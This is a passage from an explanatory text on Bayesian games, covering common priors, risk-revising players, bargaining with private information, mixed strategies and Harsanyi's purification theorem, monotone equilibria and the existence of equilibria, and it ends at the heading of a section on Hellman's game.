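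A common prior would settle the question. Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, showed that when the players' beliefs come from a common prior, that prior is essentially unique. In the investment game, the beliefs determine it as follows. If the first player sees g, she thinks it 5/8 likely that the second player also saw g and 3/8 likely that he saw b. The prior probabilities of "both saw g" and "she saw g, he saw b" must therefore be in the ratio 5 to 3. If the second player sees b, he thinks it 3/8 likely that she saw g and 5/8 likely that she saw b, so "she saw g, he saw b" and "both saw b" must be in the ratio 3 to 5. The same reasoning applies to "she saw b, he saw g". The four probabilities are therefore in the ratio 5 : 3 : 3 : 5, and because they sum to one, they must be 5/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 5/16.

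The same calculation has no solution for Rowena and Colin, because no common prior fits their beliefs. Much smaller disagreements are enough to rule out a common prior. In Kojevnikov and Song's example, each of two players has a number as her type and thinks the other's number is normally distributed around a fixed fraction of her own. If the players disagree at all about the variance of that distribution, no common prior exists.

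Without a common prior, players can all expect to gain from a bet that only moves money between them. Suppose Rowena and Colin agree to the payments below, which they will settle once the state and Colin's type are public.

| State | Colin is the first type | Colin is the second type |
|---|---|---|
| A | Rowena pays Colin 2 | Colin pays Rowena 3 |
| B | Colin pays Rowena 4 | Rowena pays Colin 3 |

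Rowena expects to gain 0.5 in either state. Colin's first type expects 3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 4 = 0.5, and his second type expects 2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 3 = 1. With a common prior, these expected gains could not all be positive. If they were, each player's ex-ante gain would be an average of positive numbers, and so positive, but the two gains must sum to zero because one player pays whatever the other receives. To say whether the bet makes the pair better off, an economist would have to choose whose probabilities to use.

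### The dispute over common priors

Theorists disagree about whether to assume a common prior. Harsanyi interpreted it as the view of a "properly informed" outside observer, who has exactly the information that all the players share. In Part III of his work, he recommends using models with a common prior unless there are special reasons not to, though he also extends the theory to games without one. In 1987, Robert Aumann defended a stronger position, that rational people should assign different probabilities only if they have different information. On this view, two players would have assigned the same probabilities before either had learned anything.

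Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists accept that people have their own utilities but not that they have their own probabilities. In Savage's theory, the standard foundation for expected utility, both come from one person's choices, and neither has to match anyone else's. Morris also argued against the common prior assumption using Aumann's 1976 theorem that people with a common prior can't "agree to disagree". If their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if they rest on different evidence. Morris argued that since apparently rational people do disagree openly and persistently, a theory that rules this out will miss something important.

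Gul raised a different objection in a 1998 comment on Aumann. Some games have an actual moment before anyone has private information, such as before the cards are dealt. In others, the players have always had their private information, and the prior is only a convenient way to write down their current beliefs. Gul argued that in the second kind of game it isn't clear what it means to require the priors to be the same. Battigalli draws the same distinction between genuine incomplete information and a real initial chance move, and notes that the mathematics can represent both.

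There is a partial answer to Gul. In the mid-1990s, several theorists, including Morris, found ways to express the common prior as a condition on current beliefs alone. For finite games, the condition is that there is no bet, with payments summing to zero, from which it is common knowledge that every player expects to gain. Rowena and Colin fail this test, which we can check without imagining a time before they had their information. The test is less practical than it sounds, because it depends on common knowledge. If the players' priors rule out the same possibilities, we can always construct a model with a common prior that matches their beliefs, their beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on up to any chosen level. So no finite list of questions about their beliefs could prove that they lack a common prior.

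Hanson (2001) announced in *Why Common Priors* that two people must have the same prior if each thinks that the process that gave them their priors was just as likely to have given each of them the other's. People whose priors differ must therefore disagree about how those priors arose. For example, each might think that their own upbringing was a better guide to the truth. This makes differing priors harder to defend but doesn't rule them out, since people do hold such views about themselves.

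The theory still has content without a common prior. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* takes up Morris's point that it is wrong to say "anything can happen" without one, and looks for results that hold when the priors differ. The definition of a Bayesian equilibrium still applies in full. The dispute over the common prior matters more for claims that need a shared ex-ante stage, such as the claim that an arrangement would make everyone better off on average.

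### Attitudes to risk that conflict with earlier plans

The proof fails for players who judge a plan by something other than its expected utility. Ordinary risk aversion does not cause this failure, because expected utility allows a player's utility to rise more slowly than her income. Liu (2026), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players*, considers players who minimise a *coherent risk measure*, a rule that assigns a number to an uncertain loss and satisfies four conditions. For example, adding a guaranteed loss of 5 must raise the number by 5, and doubling every loss must double it.

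In Liu's main example, a player looks at the worst two thirds of the possible outcomes and takes their average. There are two players, each of type G or H, and the four combinations of types are equally likely. The first player chooses S or D, and the second chooses s or d. Suppose the second player chooses d if he is G and s if he is H. The first player's losses are then:

| Her type | Her action | Loss if he is G | Loss if he is H |
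|---|---|---|---|
| G | S | 52 | 28 |
| G | D | 59 | 11 |
| H | S | 59 | 7 |
| H | D | 60 | 0 |

The plan "D if G, S if H" has four possible losses, 59, 11, 59 and 7, each with probability 1/4. The worst two thirds consist of both 59s, with total probability 1/2, and part of the 11, with probability 1/6. Their average is (59/2 + 11/6) / (2/3) = 47. Always choosing D gives about 47.4, always choosing S gives about 48.6, and "S if G, D if H" gives 49. The first plan is best, and since the game is symmetric, both players following it is an ex-ante equilibrium.

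Now suppose she learns her type and applies the same rule to the two outcomes that are still possible. As type G, she gets 46 from S and 47 from D, so she wants to switch to S. As type H, she gets 46 from S and 45 from D, so she wants to switch to D. Each type sees an improvement of 1. But if both types switch, her plan becomes "S if G, D if H", which was the worst of the four ex ante.

The conflict arises because the worst two thirds of all outcomes don't contain the worst two thirds of each type's outcomes. Ex ante, the case where both players are H is in the best third of outcomes, so it doesn't count. Once she knows she is H, part of it does count, and D looks better because it avoids a loss of 7 in that case.

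Liu solves this by letting each type revise her attitude to risk to match her share of the outcomes that counted ex ante. Under the original plan, these outcomes include five sixths of type G's cases and half of type H's. So type G now averages her worst five sixths and gets 39.8 from D and 42.4 from S. Type H averages her worst half and gets 59 from S and 60 from D. Both types now want to keep to the plan. The ex-ante risk is again a weighted sum of the conditional risks, 5/8 × 39.8 + 3/8 × 59 = 47, but the weights are no longer the types' probabilities.

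The revised attitudes also depend on the plan the players derive them from. Liu shows that if the first player derives hers from another pair of strategies, type G may look at the worst half of her outcomes and type H at the worst five sixths of hers. Both would then abandon "D if G, S if H". Revising in this way is demanding, because a player must know which equilibrium she was going to play before she can work out how cautious to be.

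Liu proves that a pair of strategies is an ex-ante equilibrium if it is an equilibrium under the attitudes derived from it. The converse needs further conditions. One is that the players' rankings of plans agree in a particular way across different revisions. Another is that every type has positive weight in the ex-ante risk, which is stronger than having positive probability.

The rule of minimising the worst possible loss shows why the weight matters. Liu notes that, without special constructions, the average and the worst case are the only two risk measures in this framework that are consistent over time. In the table above, "D if G, S if H" and always choosing S both have a worst loss of 59. No plan does better, so both are optimal ex ante. But a type G who looks at her own worst case prefers S, where it is 52, to D, where it is 59. Her choice between them does not change the ex-ante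 worst loss, because type H faces a loss of 59 anyway. Type G is therefore treated like a type with probability zero, although she will occur half the time.

Liu's players also resemble players without a common prior. In the equilibrium above, the first player acts as if she were minimising her average loss with probabilities of 3/8 for both being G, 1/4 for her being G and him H, 3/8 for the reverse, and 0 for both being H. The second player acts as if the probabilities of the two mixed cases were swapped. Conversely, Liu proves that any Bayesian equilibrium among players with inconsistent beliefs can be reinterpreted as an equilibrium among risk-averse players with a common prior. This restores a shared ex-ante stage, but Liu acknowledges that the risk measures it requires may have no natural interpretation.

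### Bargaining and delayed commitment

Even when the two conditions give the same equilibria, the ex-ante form can mislead if it is used to evaluate agreements between players. In an equilibrium, each player takes the other's strategy as given, so improving what one of her types does leaves her other types unaffected. An agreement changes both players' strategies at once, so it can make one type of a player worse off and another type of the same player better off. Her ex-ante average payoff rises if the gain outweighs the loss, even though she already knows her type when she bargains.

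Suppose two firms have to divide a contract for 100 units of work. If they can't agree, neither gets anything, and they can't make side payments. One firm has low costs and earns 3 per unit, and the other has high costs and earns 1 per unit. Each is equally likely to be the low-cost firm. Each firm learns its own costs before they negotiate, so it can infer the other's.

John Nash's bargaining solution selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Ex ante, the best agreement gives all the work to whichever firm has low costs, because each firm then expects 1/2 × 300 = 150. An even split would give each only 1/2 × 150 + 1/2 × 50 = 100. But once the firms know their costs, the high-cost firm gains nothing from the first agreement. If the low-cost firm does x units, it gains 3x and the high-cost firm gains 100 − x. The product 3x(100 − x) is largest at x = 50, so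 the solution is now an even split, with gains of 150 for the low-cost firm and 50 for the high-cost firm.

Harsanyi warned of this danger in 1968, using a numerical example of a two-person cooperative game to argue that the normal form is often "a highly unsatisfactory representation of the game situation". The normal form assumes early binding, which he called *immediate commitment*, but he held that games of private information involve *delayed commitment*.

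Von Neumann and Morgenstern held that players can safely consider only the normal form. Harsanyi called this the Normalization Principle and said it had "only restricted validity" for Bayesian games. It works for finding equilibria, but a theory of bargaining must account for what each type gets. If the two firms could sign a binding contract before learning their costs, this objection would not apply, and they could sensibly agree to give all the work to the low-cost firm.

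Harsanyi and Selten developed a bargaining theory along these lines in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information* (1972). Their version of Nash's product has one factor for each type, weighted by the type's probability, instead of one for each player. For the two firms, this product is largest when they split the work evenly, as they would if they bargained after learning their costs. Myerson's *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (1984) derives another generalisation of Nash's solution from three axioms, one of which covers the case where a random draw decides which player may dictate the terms.

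## How do pure and mixed Bayesian equilibria differ?

In a pure equilibrium, each type takes one definite action, as in the investment game and the first-price auction. In a mixed equilibrium, at least one type randomises. Some games have no pure equilibrium, and in others identical players behave differently in every pure equilibrium. A player who randomises must be indifferent between the actions she might take, so it is unclear why she would use the exact probabilities that the equilibrium requires. Harsanyi's answer was that she may not be randomising at all, and only appears to be because others can't see her reasons.

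### Four ways to describe a strategy

A *pure strategy* assigns one action to each type. A *mixed strategy* is a lottery over pure strategies. In the investment game, a player with a mixed strategy randomly draws one of her four rules before seeing her signal, then follows it. Brown University's notes call mixed strategies "complicated objects" because they are probability distributions over functions. A *behavioural strategy* is simpler. The player learns her type, then randomises over actions with probabilities that can depend on it.

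Suppose one player tosses a coin to choose between "always" and "never", while another tosses a coin to choose between "only on g" and "only on b". Their mixed strategies have no rule in common, yet both players invest with probability 1/2 after either signal. The strategies differ in how a player's action after g is linked to what she would have done after b. Since she gets only one signal, this link affects nobody's payoff, and both mixed strategies give the same behavioural strategy. To turn that behavioural strategy into a mixed one, a player can toss a separate coin for each signal in advance and write down the results as a rule, which gives each of the four rules probability 1/4. With ten types and two actions, a behavioural strategy takes ten numbers to describe and a mixed strategy takes 1,023.

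Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two kinds of strategy are equivalent in any finite game with *perfect recall*, where players never forget what they knew or did. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, prove a version for continuous action sets. Without perfect recall, the equivalence can fail. For example, a player who must guess twice and forgets her first guess can ensure that her two random guesses match by choosing a plan at random beforehand, but not by tossing a new coin each time. In the games considered here, each player moves once, so she only has to remember her signal.

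Milgrom and Weber (1985) introduced a fourth description, the *distributional strategy*, in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information*. It is a joint probability distribution over a player's type and action that gives each type its prior probability. If a player invests half the time after g and never after b, her distributional strategy gives probability 1/4 to "g, invest", 1/4 to "g, wait" and 1/2 to "b, wait". An observer who recorded the signals and actions of many such players would find these frequencies, which fits Milgrom and Weber's emphasis on the "empirical predictions" of game theory.

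Dividing a distributional strategy by the probability of each type recovers the behavioural strategy, except at types with probability zero. The bidder who bids half her value unless it is exactly 0.8 has the same distributional strategy as one who always bids half. Distributional strategies therefore fit the ex-ante condition better than the conditional one. They make existence proofs with a continuum of types easier, though *Generalized Equilibrium Results for Games with Incomplete Information* later used behavioural strategies to improve on Milgrom and Weber's existence result.

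Terminology varies between authors. Khan, Rath and Sun (2006), in *The Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem and purification in atomless finite-action games*, and Liu use "mixed" for what Milgrom and Weber call "behavioural".

### When a type is willing to randomise

A type's expected payoff from a lottery is the weighted average of her expected payoffs from the actions in it. If one of those actions were worse for her than another, she could gain by never using it. So a behavioural strategy is a best reply only if each type is indifferent, given her beliefs, among the actions she uses, and no unused action would give her more.

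In a mixed Bayesian equilibrium, a player must be indifferent at each type that mixes, not just on average over her types. In the investment game, suppose the second player invests with probability 2/3 after g and waits after b. Before the first player sees her signal, she gives him a 1/3 chance of investing, so "always invest" is worth 1 − 3(1/3) = 0 to her, the same as "never invest". But once she sees g, investing is worth 2.5 − 3(5/8)(2/3) = 1.25, and once she sees b, it is worth −0.5 − 3(3/8)(2/3) = −1.25, so neither type is indifferent. Tossing a coin between "always invest" and "never invest" would give her an expected payoff of 0, while investing only after g would give her 0.625.

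If the loss from investing together is 4.5 instead of 3, "invest only on g" is no longer a best reply to itself. The game now has two pure equilibria, in which one player invests only on g and the other never invests. It also has a mixed equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. If each invests with probability q after g and waits after b, a g-type's expected payoff from investing is 2.5 − 4.5(5/8)q. This is zero when q = 8/9, which makes each g-type indifferent between investing and waiting, while each b-type strictly prefers to wait.

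Players can be unpredictable without randomising. In the original game, a player who invests only on g makes a definite choice after each signal, but to her opponent she invests with probability 5/8 or 3/8, depending on his own signal. A bidder who always bids half her value looks to her rival like someone picking a number at random between 0 and 0.5. In both cases, the other player's best reply is the same as if she had randomised with those probabilities.

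### A mixed equilibrium when both signals are public

Suppose both players in the investment game can see both signals, and one is g and the other is b. The good state then has probability 1/2, so investing alone has an expected payoff of 1/2 × 4 − 1/2 × 2 = 1. If both invest, each expects 1 − 3 = −2. The table shows her expected payoff first and his second.

| | He invests | He waits |
|---|---|---|
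| She invests | −2, −2 | 1, 0 |
| She waits | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

In each of the two pure equilibria, exactly one player invests. There is also a symmetric mixed equilibrium. If one player invests with probability q, the other's expected payoff from investing is 1 − 3q. The payoff from waiting is 0, so the other player is indifferent when q = 1/3. When both invest with this probability, the chance that both invest is 1/9, the chance that exactly one does is 4/9, and the chance that neither does is 4/9. Each player's expected payoff is then 0, whereas in either pure equilibrium the two players' payoffs add up to 1.

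The players could also use the signals to decide who invests. The signals are useless here as evidence about the state, but they still distinguish the players, so the rule "whoever saw g invests" gives one of the two pure equilibria without favouring either player in advance.

In the mixed equilibrium, each player's probability of investing depends on the other's payoffs. Suppose she becomes keener on the project, so that investing gives her 1 more than before. Investing is now worth 2 − 3q to her, so she is indifferent only if he invests with probability 2/3, up from 1/3. Her own probability stays at 1/3, because that is what keeps him indifferent. This is hard to believe as a description of how she decides, since every probability gives her the same payoff and she has no reason of her own to pick 1/3.

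### Harsanyi's purification theorem

Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, replaced the randomising with small private differences in payoffs. In the game with public signals, suppose each player gets an extra e × u from investing, where e is a small number known to both players. Each player's u is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and only she knows it. It might reflect her mood, or how much she enjoys taking part in projects of this kind.

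Her u is now her type. If he invests with probability q, investing is worth 1 − 3q + eu to her. This rises with u, so she invests if u is above some cutoff c and waits if it is below. If he uses the same cutoff, he invests with probability q = 1 − c. A player exactly at the cutoff is indifferent, so

1 − 3(1 − c) + ec = 0

and therefore c = 2/(3 + e). Each player invests with probability 1 − c = (1 + e)/(3 + e).

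| e | Cutoff for u | Probability of investing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.645 | 0.355 |
| 0.01 | 0.664 | 0.336 |
| Limit as e shrinks to 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

No player randomizes in this equilibrium. Every type strictly prefers her action, except the type exactly at the cutoff, which has probability zero. But the other player doesn't know her type, so from his point of view she invests with probability of about one third. This is almost the same behaviour as in the mixed equilibrium, but it doesn't require an indifferent player to choose the right probability.

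The same limit holds for any continuous distribution of u between 0 and 1, not just the uniform one. The indifferent player still has 3q − 1 = ec, and ec lies between 0 and e. So q lies between 1/3 and (1 + e)/3, and it approaches 1/3 as e shrinks to 0.

Harsanyi proved that this works for every equilibrium of almost every game with finitely many players and actions. He adds a separate small random disturbance to each player's payoff from each combination of actions, and only that player observes it. The disturbances must be independent across players and have continuous distributions. As they shrink, the disturbed games have pure Bayesian equilibria whose action probabilities approach those of the original equilibrium. Game Theory 101's *The Purification Theorem* describes "almost all" mixed equilibria as limits of pure equilibria in games with slightly uncertain payoffs.

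The exceptions are games whose payoffs happen to satisfy an exact equality. Suppose a player gets 0 whatever she and everyone else do. Investing with probability 0.7 is then an equilibrium strategy for her. But if a small disturbance to her payoff from investing is equally likely to be positive or negative, she invests half the time, however small the disturbance is. She would invest with probability 0.7 only if the disturbance were positive 70 percent of the time, so the limit here depends on which disturbance we choose.

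The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will follow. If e is below 2, the disturbed investment game still has two equilibria in which one player always invests and the other never does, because even the largest bonus can't make up for an expected loss of 2. Harsanyi's argument explains why players who expect the mixed equilibrium would follow it, but not why they would expect it rather than one of the other two.

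### Is mixing really hidden information?

One objection to Harsanyi's interpretation is that the hidden reasons have so little effect on payoffs. When e is 0.01, a player who chooses the worse action given her bonus loses less than 0.007. If it takes any effort to find out how she feels about the project, she may not bother, and then nothing keeps her probability of investing near 1/3. A supporter can reply that many real players have preferences of a noticeable size that others can't see. That is a good defence of the disturbed game with a larger e, but the equilibrium of that game may not be close to the mixed one. With e = 1, for example, each player invests half the time.

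The independence assumption is harder to defend, because moods and tastes often have common causes. Suppose both players' choices depend on the weather, which they both see. She could invest when it is sunny and he could invest when it rains. If sun and rain are equally likely, each has an expected payoff of 1/2. Neither would want to deviate, since on any day they are playing one of the two pure equilibria. So if hidden influences explain why people's choices look random, whether the result resembles the mixed equilibrium depends on whether the players share those influences.

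If u is a fixed trait, a player who meets the same opponent every week will always make the same choice, and the opponent can learn to predict it. Her behaviour keeps looking random to him only if u changes between meetings. Sometimes deliberate randomising is the more natural explanation. A footballer taking a penalty wants to avoid any pattern the goalkeeper could read, and tossing a coin is safer than following her mood, because her mood might show on her face.

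Harsanyi's idea has still proved useful. Lubensky (2014), in *Purification*, applies it to two firms that set prices at the same time. Some customers visit only one shop, while others visit both and buy where it is cheaper. Suppose each unit costs 1 to supply, customers will pay up to 4, half of them compare prices, and a quarter are loyal to each firm. There is no pure equilibrium. If the firms charged the same price above cost, either could win all the customers who compare prices by charging slightly less, but if prices fell close to cost, a firm would earn more by charging its loyal customers 4 and losing the others.

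In the mixed equilibrium, every price a firm uses must earn the same as charging 4 to loyal customers alone, which is 3 × 1/4 = 0.75. Prices therefore range from 2 to 4, with half of them above 2.5 and a quarter above 3. Suppose instead that each firm's cost varies slightly around 1 and only that firm knows it. Lubensky finds a pure equilibrium in which the price depends on the firm's cost. As the range of costs shrinks, the distribution of prices approaches the mixed one. Firms with higher costs charge more, so in the limit the quarter of firms with the highest costs charge more than 3, even though their costs are almost the same as everyone else's.

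Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024), in *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, extend the approach to games with several moves. They add an independent disturbance to each player's payoff at every possible end of the game. They do this to work out what a player should infer when her opponent makes a move that had probability zero in equilibrium, which Bayes' rule can't determine.

### When private information makes mixing unnecessary

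Harsanyi's purification is approximate, because the disturbed game matches the original only in the limit. If players already have enough private information, we can replace randomising with definite choices exactly. For example, in the investment game with a loss of 4.5, each player might also see a private random number between 0 and 1 that is independent of everything else. A g-type can then invest if her number is below 8/9 and wait otherwise. The other player faces the same probabilities as before, so this is a pure equilibrium. It doesn't solve the puzzle about motives, though, since every g-type is still indifferent and has no reason to consult her number.

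*Private Information and Pure-Strategy Equilibria* (Radner and Rosenthal, 1982) proved that a pure equilibrium exists if there are finitely many players and actions, and each player's private observation has an *atomless* distribution and is independent of the other players' observations and payoffs. Atomless means that no single value has positive probability, so a player's types can be divided into groups of any size. Because of independence, the other players care only about how large those groups are.

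Milgrom and Weber allowed types to depend on each other through a common state, which can take finitely many values. Once the state is known, types are independent. A player's payoff can depend on the state, her own type and everyone's actions, but not directly on the others' types. The replacement rule now has to give the right probability of each action in every state at once.

Suppose signals lie between 0 and 1, with density 2t in the good state and 2(1 − t) in the bad state, so high signals are good news. In some equilibrium, every type of one player is indifferent and invests with probability 1/3. If she instead invested only on signals above 2/3, she would still invest a third of the time overall, but with probability 5/9 in the good state and 1/9 in the bad one. That could change what the other players want to do. If she invested only on signals between 1/3 and 2/3, the probability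 would be 1/3 in both states, and the other players would not be affected.

Aryeh Dvoretzky, Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1951 that such a division of types is always possible with finitely many atomless distributions and finitely many actions. They used this result to remove randomness from statistical decision rules and from two-person games of pure conflict. Khan and colleagues show that it also gives Milgrom and Weber's result, when combined with a proof that the pure strategy gives each type an action she was already willing to use. Milgrom and Weber credited the 1951 work with that proof, but it didn't contain one, so Khan and colleagues supply it.

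They also show why matching the probabilities of actions isn't enough by itself. In their example, a single player has a type between 0 and 1 and chooses action 0 or 1. She gets 1 if her type is below 1/2 and she chooses action 0, and 0 otherwise. If she tosses a coin whatever her type, she gets 1/4 on average. If she takes action 1 when her type is below 1/2 and action 0 otherwise, she still uses each action half the time but always gets 0. This loss can't happen when the starting point is an equilibrium, because types randomise only among actions that are equally good for them, and the rule only reassigns types among those actions.

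### Correlated types and other obstacles

Radner and Rosenthal also gave an example with correlated types and no pure equilibrium. The game is matching pennies, in which each player chooses heads or tails. The first player wins 1 from the second if the choices match and loses 1 otherwise. Each player sees a number that has no effect on payoffs. The pair of numbers is uniformly distributed over all pairs between 0 and 1 in which the first player's number is at most the second's.

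Suppose the first player chooses heads if her number is below 1/2 and tails otherwise. If the second player's number is 0.4, he knows that hers is at most 0.4 and that she will choose heads, so he chooses tails and wins. To prevent this, she must split the numbers below 0.4 evenly between heads and tails, and do the same for the numbers below every other number he might see. But then the numbers between any two of these must also be split evenly, however close together the two are, and a rule that gives each number a definite choice can't achieve that.

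This rules out every pure equilibrium. Either player can guarantee an expected payoff of 0 by tossing a coin, whatever number she sees. Since the payoffs sum to zero, no type with positive weight in the average can expect more than 0 in equilibrium. So almost every type of the second player must be unable to exploit the first player's rule, and no pure rule achieves this.

She can come close by dividing the range into 100 equal strips and alternating between heads and tails. If he does the same, neither can gain more than 0.02 on average by changing strategy. However, if his number is 0.005, he still knows what she will do, so the pair is an approximate equilibrium under the ex-ante condition but not under the conditional one. *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* (1983) proves more generally that, under fairly weak conditions on the players' information, a pure strategy can replace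 any mixed one with little effect on anyone's expected payoff, whatever strategies the others use.

According to *Pure Bayesian Nash equilibrium for Bayesian games with multidimensional vector Types* (2023), a condition called "coarser inter-player information" is necessary and sufficient for pure equilibria. Roughly, each player must have some private information that is irrelevant to the other players' decisions, which she can use instead of a coin flip to vary her action. In the matching-pennies example, a player has no such information, because every detail of her number is related to the other player's.

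A game can also lack a pure equilibrium when players have a continuum of actions. *On a private information game without pure strategy equilibria* (1999) describes a two-player game with no pure equilibrium that satisfies all the usual conditions except that each player chooses a number between −1 and 1. With finitely many types, it can be hard in practice to find out whether a pure equilibrium exists. A computer can check each cell of the payoff table in an ordinary two-player game, but the number of pure strategies in a Bayesian game grows exponentially with the number of types. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* proves that the problem is NP-hard even for symmetric two-player games in which all combinations of types are equally likely, so a fast general method probably doesn't exist.

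### Monotone equilibria and single crossing

In many economic games, types and actions have a natural order, and we expect higher types to take higher actions. For example, bidders with higher values bid more, and firms with higher costs charge more. A strategy is *monotone* if the action never falls as the type rises. *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games* (Athey, 2001) proved that a monotone pure equilibrium exists if a *single crossing condition* holds. The condition is that when the other players use monotone strategies and some type prefers a higher action to a lower one, every higher type also prefers the higher action.

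The first-price auction satisfies this condition. Against a rival who bids half his value, a bid of 0.5 always wins and a bid of 0.3 wins with probability 0.6. For a bidder with value v, the expected gain from bidding 0.5 instead of 0.3 is (v − 0.5) − 0.6(v − 0.3) = 0.4v − 0.32. This gain rises with v because winning more often is worth more to a bidder who values the painting more. It is negative when v is below 0.8 and positive above that, so it crosses zero once, from below.

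The condition makes equilibria easier to find. With finitely many actions, a monotone strategy is a step function, which we can describe by listing the types at which the player jumps to a higher action. In the disturbed investment game, each player has one jump point, her cutoff. If she would do equally well by jumping at 0.4 or at 0.6, all the types in between must be indifferent between the two actions, so jumping at 0.5 is also a best reply. The sets of best jump points therefore have no gaps, so Athey can use a standard fixed-point theorem to show that some lists of jump points are best replies to one another. For a continuum of actions, Athey takes a sequence of equilibria with finer and finer sets of actions. The limit is an equilibrium if payoffs are continuous, and a separate argument covers auctions, where a tiny change in a bid can decide who wins.

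This approach needs atomless types, but they don't have to be independent, and payoffs can depend directly on other players' types. However, correlation can break the single crossing condition. Suppose the project in the investment game pays 4 in the good state and 2 in the bad one, and the loss from investing together is 6. Against a player who invests only on g, a g-type gets 3.5 − 6(5/8) = −0.25 from investing, while a b-type gets 2.5 − 6(3/8) = 0.25. The good signal raises the project's expected payoff by 1, but it also makes competition more likely, which raises the expected loss by 1.5. The best reply to "only on g" is therefore "only on b". These two strategies form a pure equilibrium, but it isn't monotone, because one player invests only after the bad signal.

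*Isotone Equilibrium in Games of Incomplete Information* (McAdams, 2003) extends Athey's result to types and actions with several dimensions. In an auction of several identical items, for example, a type may list what each additional item is worth to the bidder, and an action is a list of bids. The extension requires a further condition, which holds if raising one part of an action never makes it less attractive to raise another part.

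Reny (2011), in *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, gives a simpler and more general proof that these equilibria exist. A pure strategy is a best reply exactly when it is optimal for almost every type. So a player with two best replies can follow one for some of her types and the other for the rest, and the combination is also a best reply. By gradually moving the point where she switches, Reny can shrink the set of monotone best replies to a single strategy without leaving the set. This allows him to apply a more powerful fixed-point theorem, which makes much of Athey's and McAdams's work on the shape of these sets unnecessary.

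Reny can also choose how to order the types. Suppose a risk-averse bidder wants two items and all winners pay the same price per item. If the first item becomes more valuable to her, she is better off when she wins it, so extra money matters less and the second item adds less to her utility. She may then lower her bid for the second item to keep down the price of the first. If a type counts as higher whenever neither value is lower, single crossing can fail, and McAdams gives an example with no monotone equilibrium. Reny counts a type as higher only if the value of the second item has risen enough relative to the rise in the first. If a unit of money matters at most 1.5 times as much to her at the worst outcome as at the best, the second value must rise by at least half as much as the first. With this order, a monotone equilibrium exists.

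When individual types have positive probability, some of them may still have to randomise. Reny proves that equilibria then exist that are monotone in a weaker sense, where every action a higher type uses is at least as high as every action a lower type uses. In one such equilibrium of the investment game with a loss of 4.5, the b-types always wait and the g-types invest with probability 8/9.

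## Does a Bayesian equilibrium always exist?

A finite game always has a Bayesian equilibrium if players may randomise. When types lie on a continuum, as in most auction models, existence depends on how the players' information is related. Most applied models meet a condition on this relationship that guarantees an equilibrium. Mathematicians have constructed games that violate the condition and have no equilibrium in any strategies for which expected payoffs are defined, even if players accept slightly less than their best possible payoff.

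### Finite games

In 1950 Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium, possibly a mixed one. If a Bayesian game also has finitely many types, Nash's theorem applies to Selten's version of it, which treats each type as a separate player. In the resulting equilibrium each type has her own mixed strategy, and the mixed strategies of one player's types together make up a behavioural strategy for that player, so the Bayesian game has an equilibrium in behavioural strategies. This argument needs no common prior. Jacobovic and Solan use it as a step in a longer proof.

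In the investment game, a pair of behavioural strategies is a list of four numbers between 0 and 1, the probabilities that her g-type, her b-type, his g-type and his b-type invest. Nash's proof matches each list with the best replies to it and uses a fixed-point theorem to show that some list is a best reply to itself. When the loss from investing together is 4.5, one such list is 8/9, 0, 8/9, 0. The theorem applies because the lists form a closed, bounded, finite-dimensional set, and because a small change in the probabilities changes payoffs only slightly.

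### What a continuum of types changes

With a continuum of types, a strategy consists of infinitely many numbers, and payoffs can jump. Take the investment game with one good and one bad public signal, where investing alone pays 1, investing together pays each player −2, and waiting pays 0. Suppose both players also see the same random number between 0 and 1, which doesn't affect payoffs. Divide the range into an even number of equal intervals. One player invests when the number falls in an odd-numbered interval, and the other when it falls in an even-numbered one. Exactly one of them always invests, as when the players followed the weather, so this is an equilibrium in which each has an expected payoff of 1/2.

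As the strips get narrower, each player's behaviour over any fixed interval looks more and more like "invest with probability 1/2 whatever the number". But if both players did this, they would invest together a quarter of the time, and each would expect 1/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = −1/4, so either would do better to wait. The limit of these equilibria is therefore not an equilibrium, because it loses the coordination between the players. This game has other equilibria, such as one player always investing, but a proof that relies on taking limits can't be used to find them.

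Strategies on a continuum must also be *measurable*, which means roughly that the set of types who take each action has a well-defined probability. Some sets are so irregular that no probability can consistently be assigned to them. *A Game with No Bayesian Approximate Equilibria* (Hellman, 2012) gives two reasons for excluding strategies based on such sets: nobody can construct these strategies explicitly, and their payoffs have no well-defined expected value.

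### Milgrom and Weber's condition

Milgrom and Weber's 1985 paper on distributional strategies proved that an ex-ante equilibrium exists if payoffs are continuous in actions, action sets are compact (a closed interval, for example), and the players have *absolutely continuous information*. This last condition means that any event with probability zero when players' types are drawn independently must also have probability zero under the actual distribution of types. The actual distribution then has a density relative to independent draws, which measures how much more or less likely each combination of types is than it would be under independence.

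In the investment game, both players see g with probability 5/16, compared with 1/4 if the signals were independent, so the density is 5/4. For one g and one b it is 3/4. A g-type can therefore treat the other player's signal as a fair coin toss if she multiplies her payoffs by these densities. If the other player invests only on g, her payoff from investing is 0.4 when he also saw g and 1 when he saw b. Her expected payoff from investing is then 1/2 × 5/4 × 0.4 + 1/2 × 3/4 × 1 = 0.625, as before.

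The condition fails when both players see the same continuous signal exactly, such as a number between 0 and 1. Their types are then always equal, while two independent draws would be equal with probability zero. If they instead see the signal rounded to one of ten equally likely values, each matching pair has probability 1/10, compared with 1/100 under independence, so the density is 10. With a thousand values the density is 1,000, and it grows without limit as the rounding becomes finer.

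A density prevents the kind of failure in the strips example because it spreads each type's belief over a range of the other player's types. If one player's action varies very rapidly with his type, the other responds only to the average. The matching-pennies game with correlated numbers has a density, so the theorem guarantees that it has a mixed equilibrium, although it has no pure one.

### Hellman's game

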